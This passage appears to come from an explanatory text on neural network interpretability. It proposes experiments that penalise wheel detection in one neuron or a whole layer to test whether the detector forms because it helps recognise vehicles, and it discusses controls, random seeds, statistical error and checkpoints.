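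One copy of the network would train normally. The researchers would suppress wheel detection in only the chosen neuron of a second copy by adding a penalty γr² to the loss, where r is the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of wheels. Other neurons could then detect wheels instead, so a third copy needs a penalty on the whole layer. The researchers could replace r² in that penalty with the share of the variation in wheel presence that the best weighted combination of the layer's neurons predicts. A fourth copy would have an equally strong penalty on detecting an unrelated feature, to show how much damage any such penalty does.

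The copies would separate explanations that look the same in a finished network:

| Suppressing the neuron alone | Suppressing wheels in the whole layer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect | No lasting effect | The layer did not need wheels, and the neuron was a side effect or a temporary aid |
| Another neuron takes over | More errors on cars and bicycles | Wheels lower the error, but they did not need this neuron |
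| More errors on cars and bicycles | More errors on cars and bicycles | This neuron's response to wheels lowers the error, and the network does not easily replace it |

The copies with suppressed detectors test whether detecting wheels helps the network recognise vehicles, but not whether that usefulness caused the detector to form. To test that, one could train a fifth copy on the same pictures with labels that wheels do not help to predict, such as day or night. If the wheel neuron still forms, its usefulness for recognising vehicles cannot be the reason. If it forms in the normal copies but not in this one, the result directly supports the inference that it formed because it was useful for recognising vehicles.

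Several sets of starting weights are necessary because accuracy on a single class varies between runs. Suppose the difference between a normal copy and a suppressed one has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With five pairs of copies, the average difference has a standard error of 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. An average loss of 3 points would be unlikely to arise by chance, but a loss of 1 point could easily do so.

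Repeating the experiment from later checkpoints would show when the detector matters during training. If suppressing it does harm only near the beginning, the neuron in the finished network is left over from early training, however clearly it responds to wheels. Training five copies from each of five sets of starting weights already takes 25 runs for one neuron and one checkpoint, so it is more practical to start with small networks. The penalties also require someone to label the wheels in the training pictures, so the method works only for features people can already name.
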